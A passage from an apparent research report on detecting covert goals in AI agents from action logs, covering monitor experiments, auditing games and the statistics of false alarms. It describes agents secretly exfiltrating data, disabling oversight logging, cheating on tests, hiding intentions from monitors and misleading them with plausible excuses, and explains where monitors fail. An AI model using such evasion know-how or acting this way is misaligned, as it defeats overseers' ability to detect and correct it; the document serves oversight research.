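Groups of drones can cause errors earlier, during tracking. Small drones that fly close together are hard to separate on radar, and when two tracks cross, the software may swap them. A destination estimate that combines one drone's earlier path with another's current position can be wrong even when its calculated probability is high, much as the *Vincennes* crew may have attributed a distant aircraft's descent to an airliner. Liang and colleagues' method follows each object separately, and they leave coordinated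 groups and deliberate evasion to future work. Even with perfect tracks, the purpose of one drone may depend on the others. A drone that hovers well outside the zone looks harmless on its own, but it could be filming the target for the rest of the group.

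## Detecting covert goals in language-model agents from their actions

An AI agent's log usually gives an overseer more information than a drone's radar track does, because it includes the agent's commands and its messages to the user. The overseer may also know the agent's task. An action-only monitor uses this record to estimate the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal other than its task.

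### From transcript to alarm

The monitor's input is a transcript of one job, consisting of the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, their results and the agent's reply. A program first removes the chain of thought and, in experiments, the message that assigned the hidden task. The monitor then follows a prompt that describes what to look for, writes a short analysis and gives a score. Storf and colleagues recorded a 5 whenever the monitor refused or gave no valid score.

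For the Terraform log, a monitor might write that entry 4 grants more access than the job needs, that engineers often take this shortcut, and that the agent's message to the user doesn't mention the extra access. It might then score the run 6, which would raise an alarm at a threshold of 5 but not at 7. The monitor has no more evidence than a human reader of the log, and its score is a judgement about what usually produces logs like this one.

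The format of a monitor's output matters a good deal. On synthetic transcripts, a monitor that answered only yes or no scored about 0.27 on Storf and colleagues' main measure, where guessing scores 0.10 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Averaging five yes-or-no answers raised this to about 0.50, and using a single rating from 1 to 10 raised it to 0.905. A single yes-or-no answer omits the monitor's uncertainty, so the overseer can't choose a stricter threshold.

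### Monitors tested on planted side tasks

Models rarely scheme without prompting, so Storf and colleagues had language models produce 2,000 training transcripts, half of them showing honest agents. For one set of 1,000, a model wrote each transcript in full, including the results of the agent's commands. A second model judged whether the transcript looked real and sent it back for revision if it didn't. For the other set, one model played the agent while another played the computer system and made up a plausible result for each command. This second method could also produce honest agents that made mistakes, which a monitor would have to distinguish from schemers.

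In one of the training transcripts, a researcher asks an agent to test two AI models on a set of safety questions. The agent finds 58 duplicate entries, keeps the version of each with the easier difficulty rating, and reports this as an improvement to the data. The transcript counts as covert because the agent secretly aimed to make the models look safer than they were, but an honest agent could have made the same choice for the reason this one gave. Another transcript is much easier to judge because the agent speeds up a financial company's database as requested but also sets up a job that sends customers' social security numbers to an outside address every 15 minutes.

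The 7,500 test transcripts were more realistic because the agents ran real commands in sandboxes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced a third of them, and half of the runs were honest. Outside the Terraform and banking settings, some agents secretly ran a malicious script while searching error logs, others disabled oversight logging while editing the software that runs an AI model, and others forwarded private emails while scheduling a meeting.

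Storf and colleagues measured the area under the part of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is at most 20%, then divided it by 0.20. The result is the average detection rate over that range. Guessing scores 0.10 because its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, which averages 10% over the range.

They tried 15 prompts with each of three monitor models and kept the combinations that did best on the training transcripts. On the test transcripts, these monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866, depending on which training set was used to choose them. These scores are strong for monitors developed without any real cases, but they are averages, so a monitor could score this well and still perform poorly at strict thresholds. For example, a monitor that caught 30% of covert runs at false-alarm rates below 2%, and 91% at rates from 2% to 20%, would also score about 0.85. Performance at strict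 thresholds matters most when covert goals are much rarer than in this test, where half the runs had one.

Further revision of the monitor's prompt did not reliably improve its test scores. In some trials, people studied the monitor's mistakes and revised the prompt over several rounds, while in others a program rewrote it automatically. One series of human revisions produced a significant improvement, but otherwise scores mostly stayed level or fell as the prompts began to fit quirks of the synthetic transcripts. In a pilot with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, choosing the best prompt raised the score by 0.19, and further training of the model itself produced no significant additional gain.

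Artificial training data can't fully explain this plateau, because a monitor tuned on 1,000 transcripts from the test environments scored only 0.81. Storf and colleagues suspect a broader limit on what monitors can infer without seeing inside the agent. They may be right, but that monitor had only one round of human revision. All three main monitor models also date from 2025, and a stronger model might infer more from the same logs.

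Storf and colleagues left runs with failed side tasks out of the test, because they couldn't reliably distinguish an agent that had tried and failed from one that had ignored the assignment. This makes the labels more reliable, but its effect on the scores is unclear, since a failed attempt may be clumsy and obvious or may stop before anything suspicious happens. An overseer would want to catch failed attempts too, because they are as much evidence of an agent's goal as successful ones.

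### What made monitors suspicious, and what reassured them

Storf and colleagues read the explanations that their better monitors gave. When these monitors caught a covert run, they had often flagged code that was more complicated than the task required, a difference between what the agent told the user and what it did, or special cases in code that looked like backdoors. Sometimes the agent wrote a comment that revealed that it was acting covertly, such as one mentioning that a change should be subtle.

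The monitors tended to miss runs in which the agent disclosed the suspicious step but described it as harmless, gave a plausible technical reason for it, or presented it as extra help. Disclosing the step hides the covert goal well because the agent's words then match its actions. A monitor that distrusted every such explanation would flag many honest agents, which also explain their choices. The researchers don't report how often each cue or excuse appeared, so their list is more useful for designing further tests than for estimating how many covert runs a monitor would miss.

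Monitors can also detect an action that serves a covert goal and then dismiss it. In a small experiment published in January 2026, evaluators told agents to complete side tasks during ordinary jobs without alerting a monitor. In one run, the job was to extract a secret from a small language model, and the side task was to download and run a tool that looks for ways to break into a Linux system. GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, detected the tool but judged that it could be part of the search for the secret.

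An agent's own text can mislead a monitor even when it wasn't written to do so. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues mention a few cases in OpenAI's training runs where text in an agent's final response misled the monitor. The text was probably aimed at the reward model, the program that grades answers during training. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that anyone who considers an AI system a potential adversary should treat its transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input. An action-only monitor should therefore check an agent's account of a step against the recorded result wherever possible.

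### What the chain of thought adds

In early 2025, OpenAI was training a model to write code that passed automatic tests, and the model learned to cheat. It ended the program before all the tests had run, or raised an error that made the software skip them. The cheating spread to nearly all the training tasks before the researchers fixed the flaws that allowed it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues compared two monitors on these runs. Both used GPT-4o, but one received only the agent's actions and outputs, while the other also received its chain of thought.

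The January 2026 experiment made a similar comparison with assigned side tasks. The evaluators set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs, and averaged the results over monitors ranging from weak to strong. The table shows detection rates from both studies. The GPT-5 and Claude figures, which the evaluators corrected in July 2026, cover only side tasks that succeeded.

| Behaviour | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
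|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Side tasks assigned to GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Side tasks assigned to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

Baker and colleagues report detection rates, for the two kinds of cheating combined, of 60% from actions alone and 95% with the agent's reasoning included. Precision was similar, at 81% and 77%. The precision figures are rough because the researchers told the monitors to flag any kind of cheating but counted only these two kinds as real cases. Some apparent false alarms were probably other cheats.

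Both cheats left plain evidence in the agent's code, and the researchers later used a simple text search to identify which runs to count. The action-only monitor missed 40% of cases even though it could see this evidence. The chain of thought made the evidence easier to interpret because the agent often wrote down its plan. In one example, the agent considered how to "fudge" a checking function, then made the function always report success. A better monitor might have caught many of the missed cases without seeing any reasoning.

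Some side tasks in the January 2026 experiment left almost no evidence in the agent's actions. For example, an agent can count the odd numbers in a short list entirely in its reasoning and act only to write one number in a notes file. The evaluators accept that it may be unreasonable to expect any action-only monitor to catch this. Access to the agent's reasoning helped monitors less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because they saw only summaries of it, or because they already caught most of that model's side tasks without it. Detection rates rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's, so a rate measured with one pair of models is weak evidence about another pair.

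A chain of thought can also stop being informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised an agent during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned to leave out the intention but kept cheating. This change neither helps nor hurts an overseer who sees only actions.

### Problems with the broader comparison

Guan and colleagues compared monitors that saw only actions, only reasoning, or both, with GPT-5 as the monitor. Their suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They score each monitor by

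detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Unlike precision, this score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. Monitors that saw only actions had middling scores. Those that saw only reasoning did much better, and those that saw both generally did best.

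Seeing the reasoning probably helps more here than it would in an audit for covert goals, because several of the evaluations involve thinking that leaves little trace in actions. In one type, the researchers slip a hint into a multiple-choice question and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. In another, the monitor has to work out which theorem a model used to solve a problem. A final answer such as "D" would reveal little about either. In the evaluations closest to an audit, the monitor has to detect sabotage, lying or cheating that the experimenters can confirm from the result.

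The labels used to score monitors can themselves be doubtful. Guan and colleagues found that their monitors often raised an alarm when an agent had attempted a harmful side task but failed, which the scoring counted as a false alarm. They removed some of these cases as a temporary fix. In most of the environments, the few misses also seemed to come from wrong labels, not from agents that had successfully hidden their behaviour.

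Other researchers have since rerun a set of coding problems from the suite that are supposed to be impossible without cheating. The original designers created these problems by taking a working solution and requiring one many times shorter or faster. But some of these requirements could be met without cheating. In one problem, the working solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. Any monitor that correctly classified this solution as honest would have received a lower score.

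Other limits were so absurd that the model took them for mistakes. Given a 20-character limit, it raised the limit to 2,000 in the test file and solved the problem properly. The critics lean towards calling this cheating but admit it isn't clear-cut. When they stopped counting honest solutions and edits with a reasonable excuse as cheating, the monitor's score on the two sets of length-limited problems rose by about 17 percentage points. Even with full transcripts, including the reasoning, the experimenters had trouble deciding what the agent was trying to do, and an overseer with only telemetry would find it harder.

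### Auditors who can question the model

Besides having monitors read finished transcripts, Guan and colleagues tried asking agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and this improved detection. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the agents wrote before they replied. Monitors that saw only the replies improved less, so an outsider who can question an agent but can't see its reasoning should expect a smaller gain.

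Auditors with more freedom can search for a hidden goal without starting from a suspicious transcript. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They taught it 52 invented facts about errors that reward models make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why it did so. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 separate habits.

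Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. The three teams that could search its training data discovered the goal, but the fourth team, which couldn't search the data, did not. With only four teams, skill or luck could explain some of the difference. The training data also included documents that explicitly described the reward-model errors, and there might be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident.

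Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were obvious. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain situations. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

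| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reading ready-made transcripts | 30.9% |

The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they didn't require access to the model's weights or activations. They put the model in situations where its training to keep a secret may not apply. The volume of prompts also mattered, since the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write its own prompts. Tools that read or altered activations were less successful overall, though some helped with particular models. No tool helped much with the hardest group of models, for which the average success rate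 was 22.2%.

### Why this success doesn't carry over to logs

The term "black-box" covers both querying a model and reading its logs. AuditBench's best tools all required queries, so results like these don't show that outsiders without access to a model's internals can manage well with logs alone. Some of these tools also require more control than an ordinary public account offers, such as the ability to choose the first words of the model's reply.

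The closest thing to a log in AuditBench was a set of transcripts for each model. An automated tester talked with the model and saved the 50 conversations that looked most concerning or strange. Investigators that could both read these transcripts and chat with the model did slightly worse overall than those that could only chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators who read the transcript summaries asked the model about a third as many questions. In half of these audits, the investigator used its questions to test ideas from the transcripts.

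The effect of the transcripts varied greatly between behaviours. The investigator identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits with transcripts and 17 without. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 audits with transcripts and 60 without. The tester's standard scenarios mostly offered opportunities for serious sabotage, so they gave many of the hidden behaviours little chance to appear, and a deployer's logs have the same weakness.

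One of the hidden behaviours shows why an overseer may need to choose the situations in which it observes a model. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally. An investigator that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this. When the investigator used a tool that has the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on two versions of the model. If nobody from Anthropic had used the model, its logs would contain no example of the behaviour.

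Investigators can have the right evidence and still misread it. One model became more and more excitable as a conversation went on, and although the transcript summaries described this directly, investigators took it for flattery. A monitor only has to decide whether a run looks suspicious, but an auditor has to name the goal, and thinking of the right explanation is harder than checking one that has been suggested.

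### Goals that nobody assigned

In most of these experiments, researchers gave the agent its covert goal. An agent assigned a side task has to complete it during the current job, even without a good opportunity, whereas an agent that had formed its own goal could wait for a job in which the necessary actions looked normal. It might also behave differently if it recognised a test. Researchers also chose the behaviours in AuditBench, although they instilled them through training instead of instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave traces that make these models easier to audit than ones whose problems developed more diffusely.

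The cheating that Baker and colleagues studied arose without instruction, which makes it the most realistic case here. But it was aimed at making the tests pass, which was how the assigned task measured success, and the agent usually didn't try to hide its plan in its reasoning. The cheating was also so common that the researchers noticed one of the two cheats at about the same time as their monitor flagged it. A rare goal unrelated to the task would be harder to spot.

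Rein observes that in recent incidents outside these experiments, AI systems pursuing goals their supervisors wouldn't approve of left a great deal of evidence in logs, reasoning and other telemetry. Rein concludes that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealment, although this is based only on incidents that somebody noticed.

Results from older agents may not hold for newer ones. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the UK AISI team had expected. Storf and colleagues tested only agents released in 2025.

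The monitors in these studies also judged one job at a time. A covert goal might show up only as a small preference that recurs across many of them, such as taking wider access than necessary in eleven of twelve jobs. None of the experiments tested whether a monitor could find such a pattern when no single log looked suspicious.

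## How many alarms are false when covert goals are rare

Half of the runs in Storf and colleagues' test had a hidden goal. The share in ordinary use is unknown but presumably tiny, which makes a larger fraction of alarms false. Suppose a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate checks 100,000 runs, 10 of which have a covert goal. It catches 9 of those 10 but also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,990. Only 9 of roughly 1,009 alarms are then real, a precision of 0.9%.

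With a base rate b, a detection rate D and a false-alarm rate F, the general formula is

precision = D × b / (D × b + F × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all runs that are covert and raise an alarm, and the denominator is the share that raise an alarm for any reason. Catching all 10 covert runs would raise precision only to 1.0%. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the monitor could raise only 9 false alarms across the 99,990 non-covert runs, a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%. The table gives the precision for a detection rate of 90%.

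| Base rate | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.009% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 50 | 65% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 50% |

People who build software to detect computer break-ins have long known about this problem. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software, contrary to what people had thought. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), adds that a low enough rate may sometimes be unattainable. It gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which Axelsson admits was surprising.

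Some misbehaviour is common enough for alarms to be useful. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely evaded monitors in about 2% of sessions and severely overstated their success in about 2%. One agent, for example, deleted a test and then reported that all the tests had been converted. At a base rate of 2%, 65% of alarms from the monitor in the earlier example would be correct. But agents that pursue undisclosed goals of their own are probably much rarer than agents that exaggerate their results.

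### Checking every step of a long run

A monitor that checks each step as the agent works has many chances to be wrong. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1% per step and its errors are independent, the share of innocent 500-step runs with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

To keep the false-alarm rate for whole runs at 1%, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 50,000 steps. To reach 0.009%, it could raise only one in about 5.6 million.

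But errors are rarely independent. An honest agent with an odd coding habit may set off the monitor repeatedly, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. For example, the ship detector flagged 3.5% of AIS records, and each vessel identity had about 1,800 records on average. Independent flags would have hit practically every vessel, but the detector flagged only 77% of them. With a per-step false-alarm rate of 0.1%, anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of 500-step runs could contain a false alarm, depending on how the errors cluster, so the overseer has to measure the rate on whole runs.

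Sequential tests are designed for evidence that arrives bit by bit. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the overseer updates a ratio after each new observation:

R = P(everything so far | covert goal) / P(everything so far | no covert goal)

The overseer raises an alarm when R reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. For an innocent agent, R averages 1 at every stage, so its chance of ever reaching 10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000. Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the overseer clears the agent and stops.

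This could catch an agent that keeps taking wider access than its jobs need, even if no single log looks suspicious. Suppose that honest agents take excessive access in 10% of jobs and agents with a hidden interest in access do so in 40%, independently from job to job. Each job with excessive access multiplies R by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each job without it multiplies R by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. With α at 1 in 10,000, seven jobs in a row with excessive access are enough to trigger an alarm, because 4⁷ is 16,384. An agent that takes excessive access in 40% of its jobs would trigger the alarm after about 30 jobs on average.

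The limit on false alarms depends on the 10% figure being right. If the deployer moves an honest agent to messier work, where it takes excessive access in 25% of jobs, R tends to grow and the agent will eventually trigger an alarm. An error in the 40% figure is less serious because it can delay detection but can't push the false-alarm rate above α.

Conformal calibration avoids the need for a model of honest behaviour. The overseer has the monitor score n runs that are known to be innocent, then compares each new run with them:

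p = (1 + number of innocent runs that scored at least as high) / (n + 1)

A run raises an alarm if p is at most α. An innocent run then has at most an α chance of raising one, even if the monitor is bad. If each run's score is that of its most suspicious step, this limit applies to the whole run, even when errors at different steps are not independent.

The new run must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that nothing would distinguish it if they were shuffled together. A model update or a different mix of jobs breaks this assumption. The overseer also needs confidence that the calibration runs are free of covert goals. If a few are covert, their high scores will raise the score needed to trigger an alarm, and the monitor will miss more covert runs.

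Very low false-alarm rates also require a lot of calibration data. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm limit of 0.009% requires at least 11,110 innocent runs. Storf and colleagues' scores from 1 to 10 would be too coarse for this. If one of those 11,110 runs scored 10, no new run could raise an alarm, because its score could at best tie with that one.

### Measuring how a monitor performs in use

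Precision looks excellent when half the test set is covert, as the top row of the first table shows. Storf and colleagues average the detection rate over false-alarm rates up to 20%, which avoids this problem. They also considered a measure that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates, but it becomes noisy in small samples.

If 1 in 10,000 runs has a covert goal, a 20% false-alarm rate means about 20,000 false alarms for every 100,000 runs. False-alarm rates below 0.009% make up less than a two-thousandth of the range the score averages over, so a monitor could catch nothing at those rates and lose less than 0.0005 from its score.

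The test set, with 3,750 innocent runs, is also too small to measure such low false-alarm rates. If none of those runs raised an alarm at some strict threshold, the overseer could be 95% confident only that the true false-alarm rate was below about 0.08%. At 0.08%, the precision for goals this rare would be about 10%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.009%, the overseer would need roughly 33,000 innocent runs with no false alarms.

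An overseer should therefore measure false alarms on tens of thousands of ordinary runs, at the threshold that will be used in practice. The detection rate is harder to measure. In the example, one covert run is among about 99,000 that raised no alarm, and someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Companies instead insert synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm they fear, and count how many the monitor catches.

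GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises what Anthropic and OpenAI had published from such tests. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks passed the later filters and reached a person. GovAI recommends that companies report that share, the share that reviewers then escalate, the share of traffic they monitor and the delay before detection. Outsiders could then estimate the detection rate of the whole process, provided the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

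Even a monitor with many false alarms can help estimate how common misbehaviour is. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models as auditors on agent logs labelled by hand by people at METR, which evaluates AI systems. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on tests and around 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Hall and Thompson consider these auditors extremely useful for estimating how common such behaviour is, but not feasible where it is important to catch nearly every case.

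If A is the share of runs that raise an alarm, the estimate of the base rate is

b = (A − F) / (D − F)

With a detection rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and alarms on 6.5% of runs, the estimated base rate is 2%. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.1%, this estimate would be about 0.13 percentage points too high. That error is small compared with 2% but 13 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so the method works for common misbehaviour but fails for rare covert goals.

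### Screening in stages

To save money, an overseer can screen every run with a cheap monitor and have a stronger model or a person review only the runs it flags. In the example, the cheap monitor flags 9 covert runs and about 1,000 innocent ones. Suppose the stronger model then flags 90% of those covert runs and 2% of those innocent ones, and a person spends 15 minutes on each run it flags.

| Process | Covert runs reaching a person | Innocent runs reaching a person | Precision | Reading time |
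|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 252 hours |
| Screen and stronger monitor | 8.1 | 20 | 29% | 7 hours |
| The same, but the stronger monitor clears only half of the false alarms | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% | 127 hours |

The bottom row shows the result when both monitors flag the same honest behaviour. This is a realistic concern if both are language models that read the same log and use similar criteria for what is suspicious.

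Later stages cannot recover a run that the screen has dismissed. An overseer could use two monitors and review any run that either one flags. If their misses were independent, the detection rate would rise from 90% to 99%, and the false-alarm rate would roughly double. If they missed the same runs, the detection rate would stay at 90% and the second monitor would add only false alarms.

Storf and colleagues faced a similar problem when they checked their synthetic transcripts. A filter that looked for the same signs as the monitor would have discarded the cases the monitor was likely to miss, making the monitor look better than it was. So they gave the filter a description of the expected attack, which an overseer in deployment would not have.

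In 2026, Anthropic searched in stages for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. An earlier search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained an incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. People would have needed 2.3 million hours to review them at 15 minutes each.

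The review of 481 million runs found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar severity. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would have produced about 480 false alarms, far more than the seven runs involved in real incidents. Finding the known incidents again is reassuring, but Anthropic designed the review after discovering them, so it may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

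Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Monitors that read the chain of thought would have missed this incident because they accepted that claim. Hacking classifiers would have blocked all three. An action-only monitor wouldn't read the misleading reasoning, although an agent can make the same claim in its messages or code comments. Checks that look for different things, or use different evidence, are less likely to miss the same incidents than two copies of the same reviewer.

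### Alert volumes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published figures in March 2026 on a system that monitors its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had checked tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. None triggered the highest alert level, which covers coherent scheming.

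That is about seven moderate alerts a day, and at most one for every 20,000 runs, or 0.005%. A false-alarm rate below 0.009% therefore seems achievable, at least for a monitor that also reads the chain of thought, as OpenAI's does. But we can't tell from these figures how much detection OpenAI gave up to keep false alarms that low. The absence of top-level alerts would suggest that fewer than one run in six million involved scheming if the monitor caught 90% of scheming runs, but there would also be no such alerts if it couldn't recognise well-hidden scheming. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, but GovAI objects that employees may notice only obvious cases.

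OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer system with more stages. Probes first read the model's activations. Then a model reviews runs, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and a human responds. A third-party overseer would have to replace the probes with something like a text search or a small language model.

Anthropic's process sends people about 50 runs a week after a second stage filters out false positives, according to a summary of its August 2026 risk report by the blog rud.is (2026). Anthropic's more thorough monitor, which reads both prompts and responses, checks 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. Another monitor reads only the responses and covers all extended-thinking responses from common agent software.

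Sampling limits detection even for a good monitor. If a covert run contains one incriminating tool call and the monitor checks a quarter of such calls, a 90% detection rate falls to 22.5%. If the agent makes ten incriminating calls, the monitor has a 94% chance of checking at least one. Sampling is therefore reasonable for finding persistent misbehaviour but poor for finding a single, well-chosen act.

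### Setting a threshold by the cost of mistakes

How much certainty an overseer needs depends on what happens after an alarm. If p is the probability that a run is covert, acting on the alarm is worthwhile when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false accusation). That is the case when

p > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a miss)

The costs in this table are invented, and the base rate is again 1 in 10,000. The last column shows how strongly the evidence has to favour a covert goal over an innocent explanation.

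| Overseer and action | Cost of a miss relative to a false accusation | Probability needed | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor reads the log in private | 1,000 times | 0.1% | 10 to 1 |
| Platform suspends the agent's account | 20 times | 4.8% | 500 to 1 |
| Regulator publicly accuses the company | One ninth | 90% | 90,000 to 1 |

The original monitor's detection rate is 90 times its false-alarm rate, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a covert goal by 90. That justifies reading the log but not suspending the account. A second alarm, from the stronger monitor, raises the combined factor to about 4,000 if the two monitors' errors are independent, which is enough evidence for the platform but far too little for the regulator.

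An auditor can therefore use a lax threshold, limited mainly by the hours available to read flagged cases. The same auditor would need much stronger evidence to name a covert goal in a published report, because the claim could damage a company as badly as a regulator's accusation. A platform may choose a stricter threshold than the public would like, since wrongful suspensions lose it customers, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a missed covert goal.

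Overseers can also put off the decision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. An overseer could restrict an AI agent's permissions while collecting more logs. Waiting without restrictions is riskier, because an agent that takes excessive access in 40% of its jobs could do about 30 more jobs before the sequential test raised an alarm.

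## How well an agent can hide a goal in ordinary-looking actions

If honest agents take excessive access in 10% of jobs, the sequential test needs about 30 jobs to catch an agent that does so 40% of the time. To catch one that does so 12% of the time, it would need about 4,400 jobs on average, even if the overseer had tuned it to that rate. The closer a covert agent's behaviour is to an honest agent's, the less any test can achieve, and a short proof shows by how much.

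### The most any test can achieve

Let P₀(x) be the probability that an honest agent produces log x, and P₁(x) the probability that a covert agent produces the same log. A test picks a set A of logs that raise an alarm. Its detection rate is the sum of P₁ over A, and its false-alarm rate is the sum of P₀ over A, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)], over the logs in A

This sum is largest when A contains every log that is more probable from a covert agent, and no others. P₁ and P₀ each add up to 1, so whatever P₁ gains over P₀ on those logs, it loses on the rest. The largest possible sum is therefore half the total of the differences, ignoring their signs:

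V = ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|, over all logs

Statisticians call V the total variation distance. No test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than V. This also holds for tests that make some decisions at random, because their rates are averages of the rates of non-random tests.

Suppose a job can produce only three kinds of log:

| Log | Honest agent | Covert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | 90% | 80% |
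| Broad permissions | 9% | 15% |
| Broad permissions, and the agent opens the payroll | 1% | 5% |

The differences are 10, 6 and 4 percentage points, so V is 10 points. An alarm on all broad permissions reaches this limit, with a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. An alarm only when the agent opens the payroll has a gap of 4 points between the two rates, but an overseer may still prefer it because its precision is higher.

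If honest and covert agents produce every log equally often, V is zero. However capable the monitor is, its tests then flag both at the same rate, and their precision equals the base rate, so the overseer would do as well by picking logs at random.

V is hard to compute for long logs, but Pinsker's inequality gives a cap. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use it to study a radio operator who sends messages while a warden listens for any transmission. It relies on the relative entropy K, which is the average over honest behaviour of ln(P₀/P₁), measured in nats:

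V ≤ √(K/2)

Relative entropies add up across independent actions, so n actions with relative entropy K each have a total of nK. If K is 0.0001 nats, √(nK/2) is about 0.22 for 1,000 actions and 0.71 for 10,000.

A divergence of 0.0001 nats is small but not exotic. It is roughly the difference between an honest agent that changes permissions in 1% of its actions and a covert agent that does so in 1.15%. For this case it is possible to work out what the best test would achieve:

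| Actions in the log | Cap from Pinsker's inequality | Best possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.70 |

The cap is always at least as high as the true limit, and *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio* (2025) notes that it is loose for many pairs of distributions. Even the last column overstates what the overseer can detect, because the best test requires knowing exactly how often both kinds of agent change permissions. To catch 90% of these covert agents at the 0.009% false-alarm rate required when such goals are rare, the overseer would need a log of more than 100,000 actions.

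### When one act is enough

These figures assume that the agent leaves a little evidence in every action. An agent whose goal needs only one act might do 10,000 jobs exactly as an honest agent would, then copy the payroll during the next one. V could be zero for the log that ends just before the copying, however long that log is, and close to 1 for the complete log.

Some goals require preparation, but that preparation may be weak evidence of the goal. Suppose the agent first needs a broad role like the one in the Terraform example, and honest agents create such roles in 10% of similar jobs. Even if every covert agent creates one, seeing it multiplies the odds of a covert goal by only 10. From a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that brings the probability to about 1 in 1,000, which might justify reading the log but little else. An overseer worried about decisive acts therefore has to control the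 acts themselves, for example by requiring approval before anyone reads the payroll, or change the system so that preparation is stronger evidence.

### Worst-case distinctiveness

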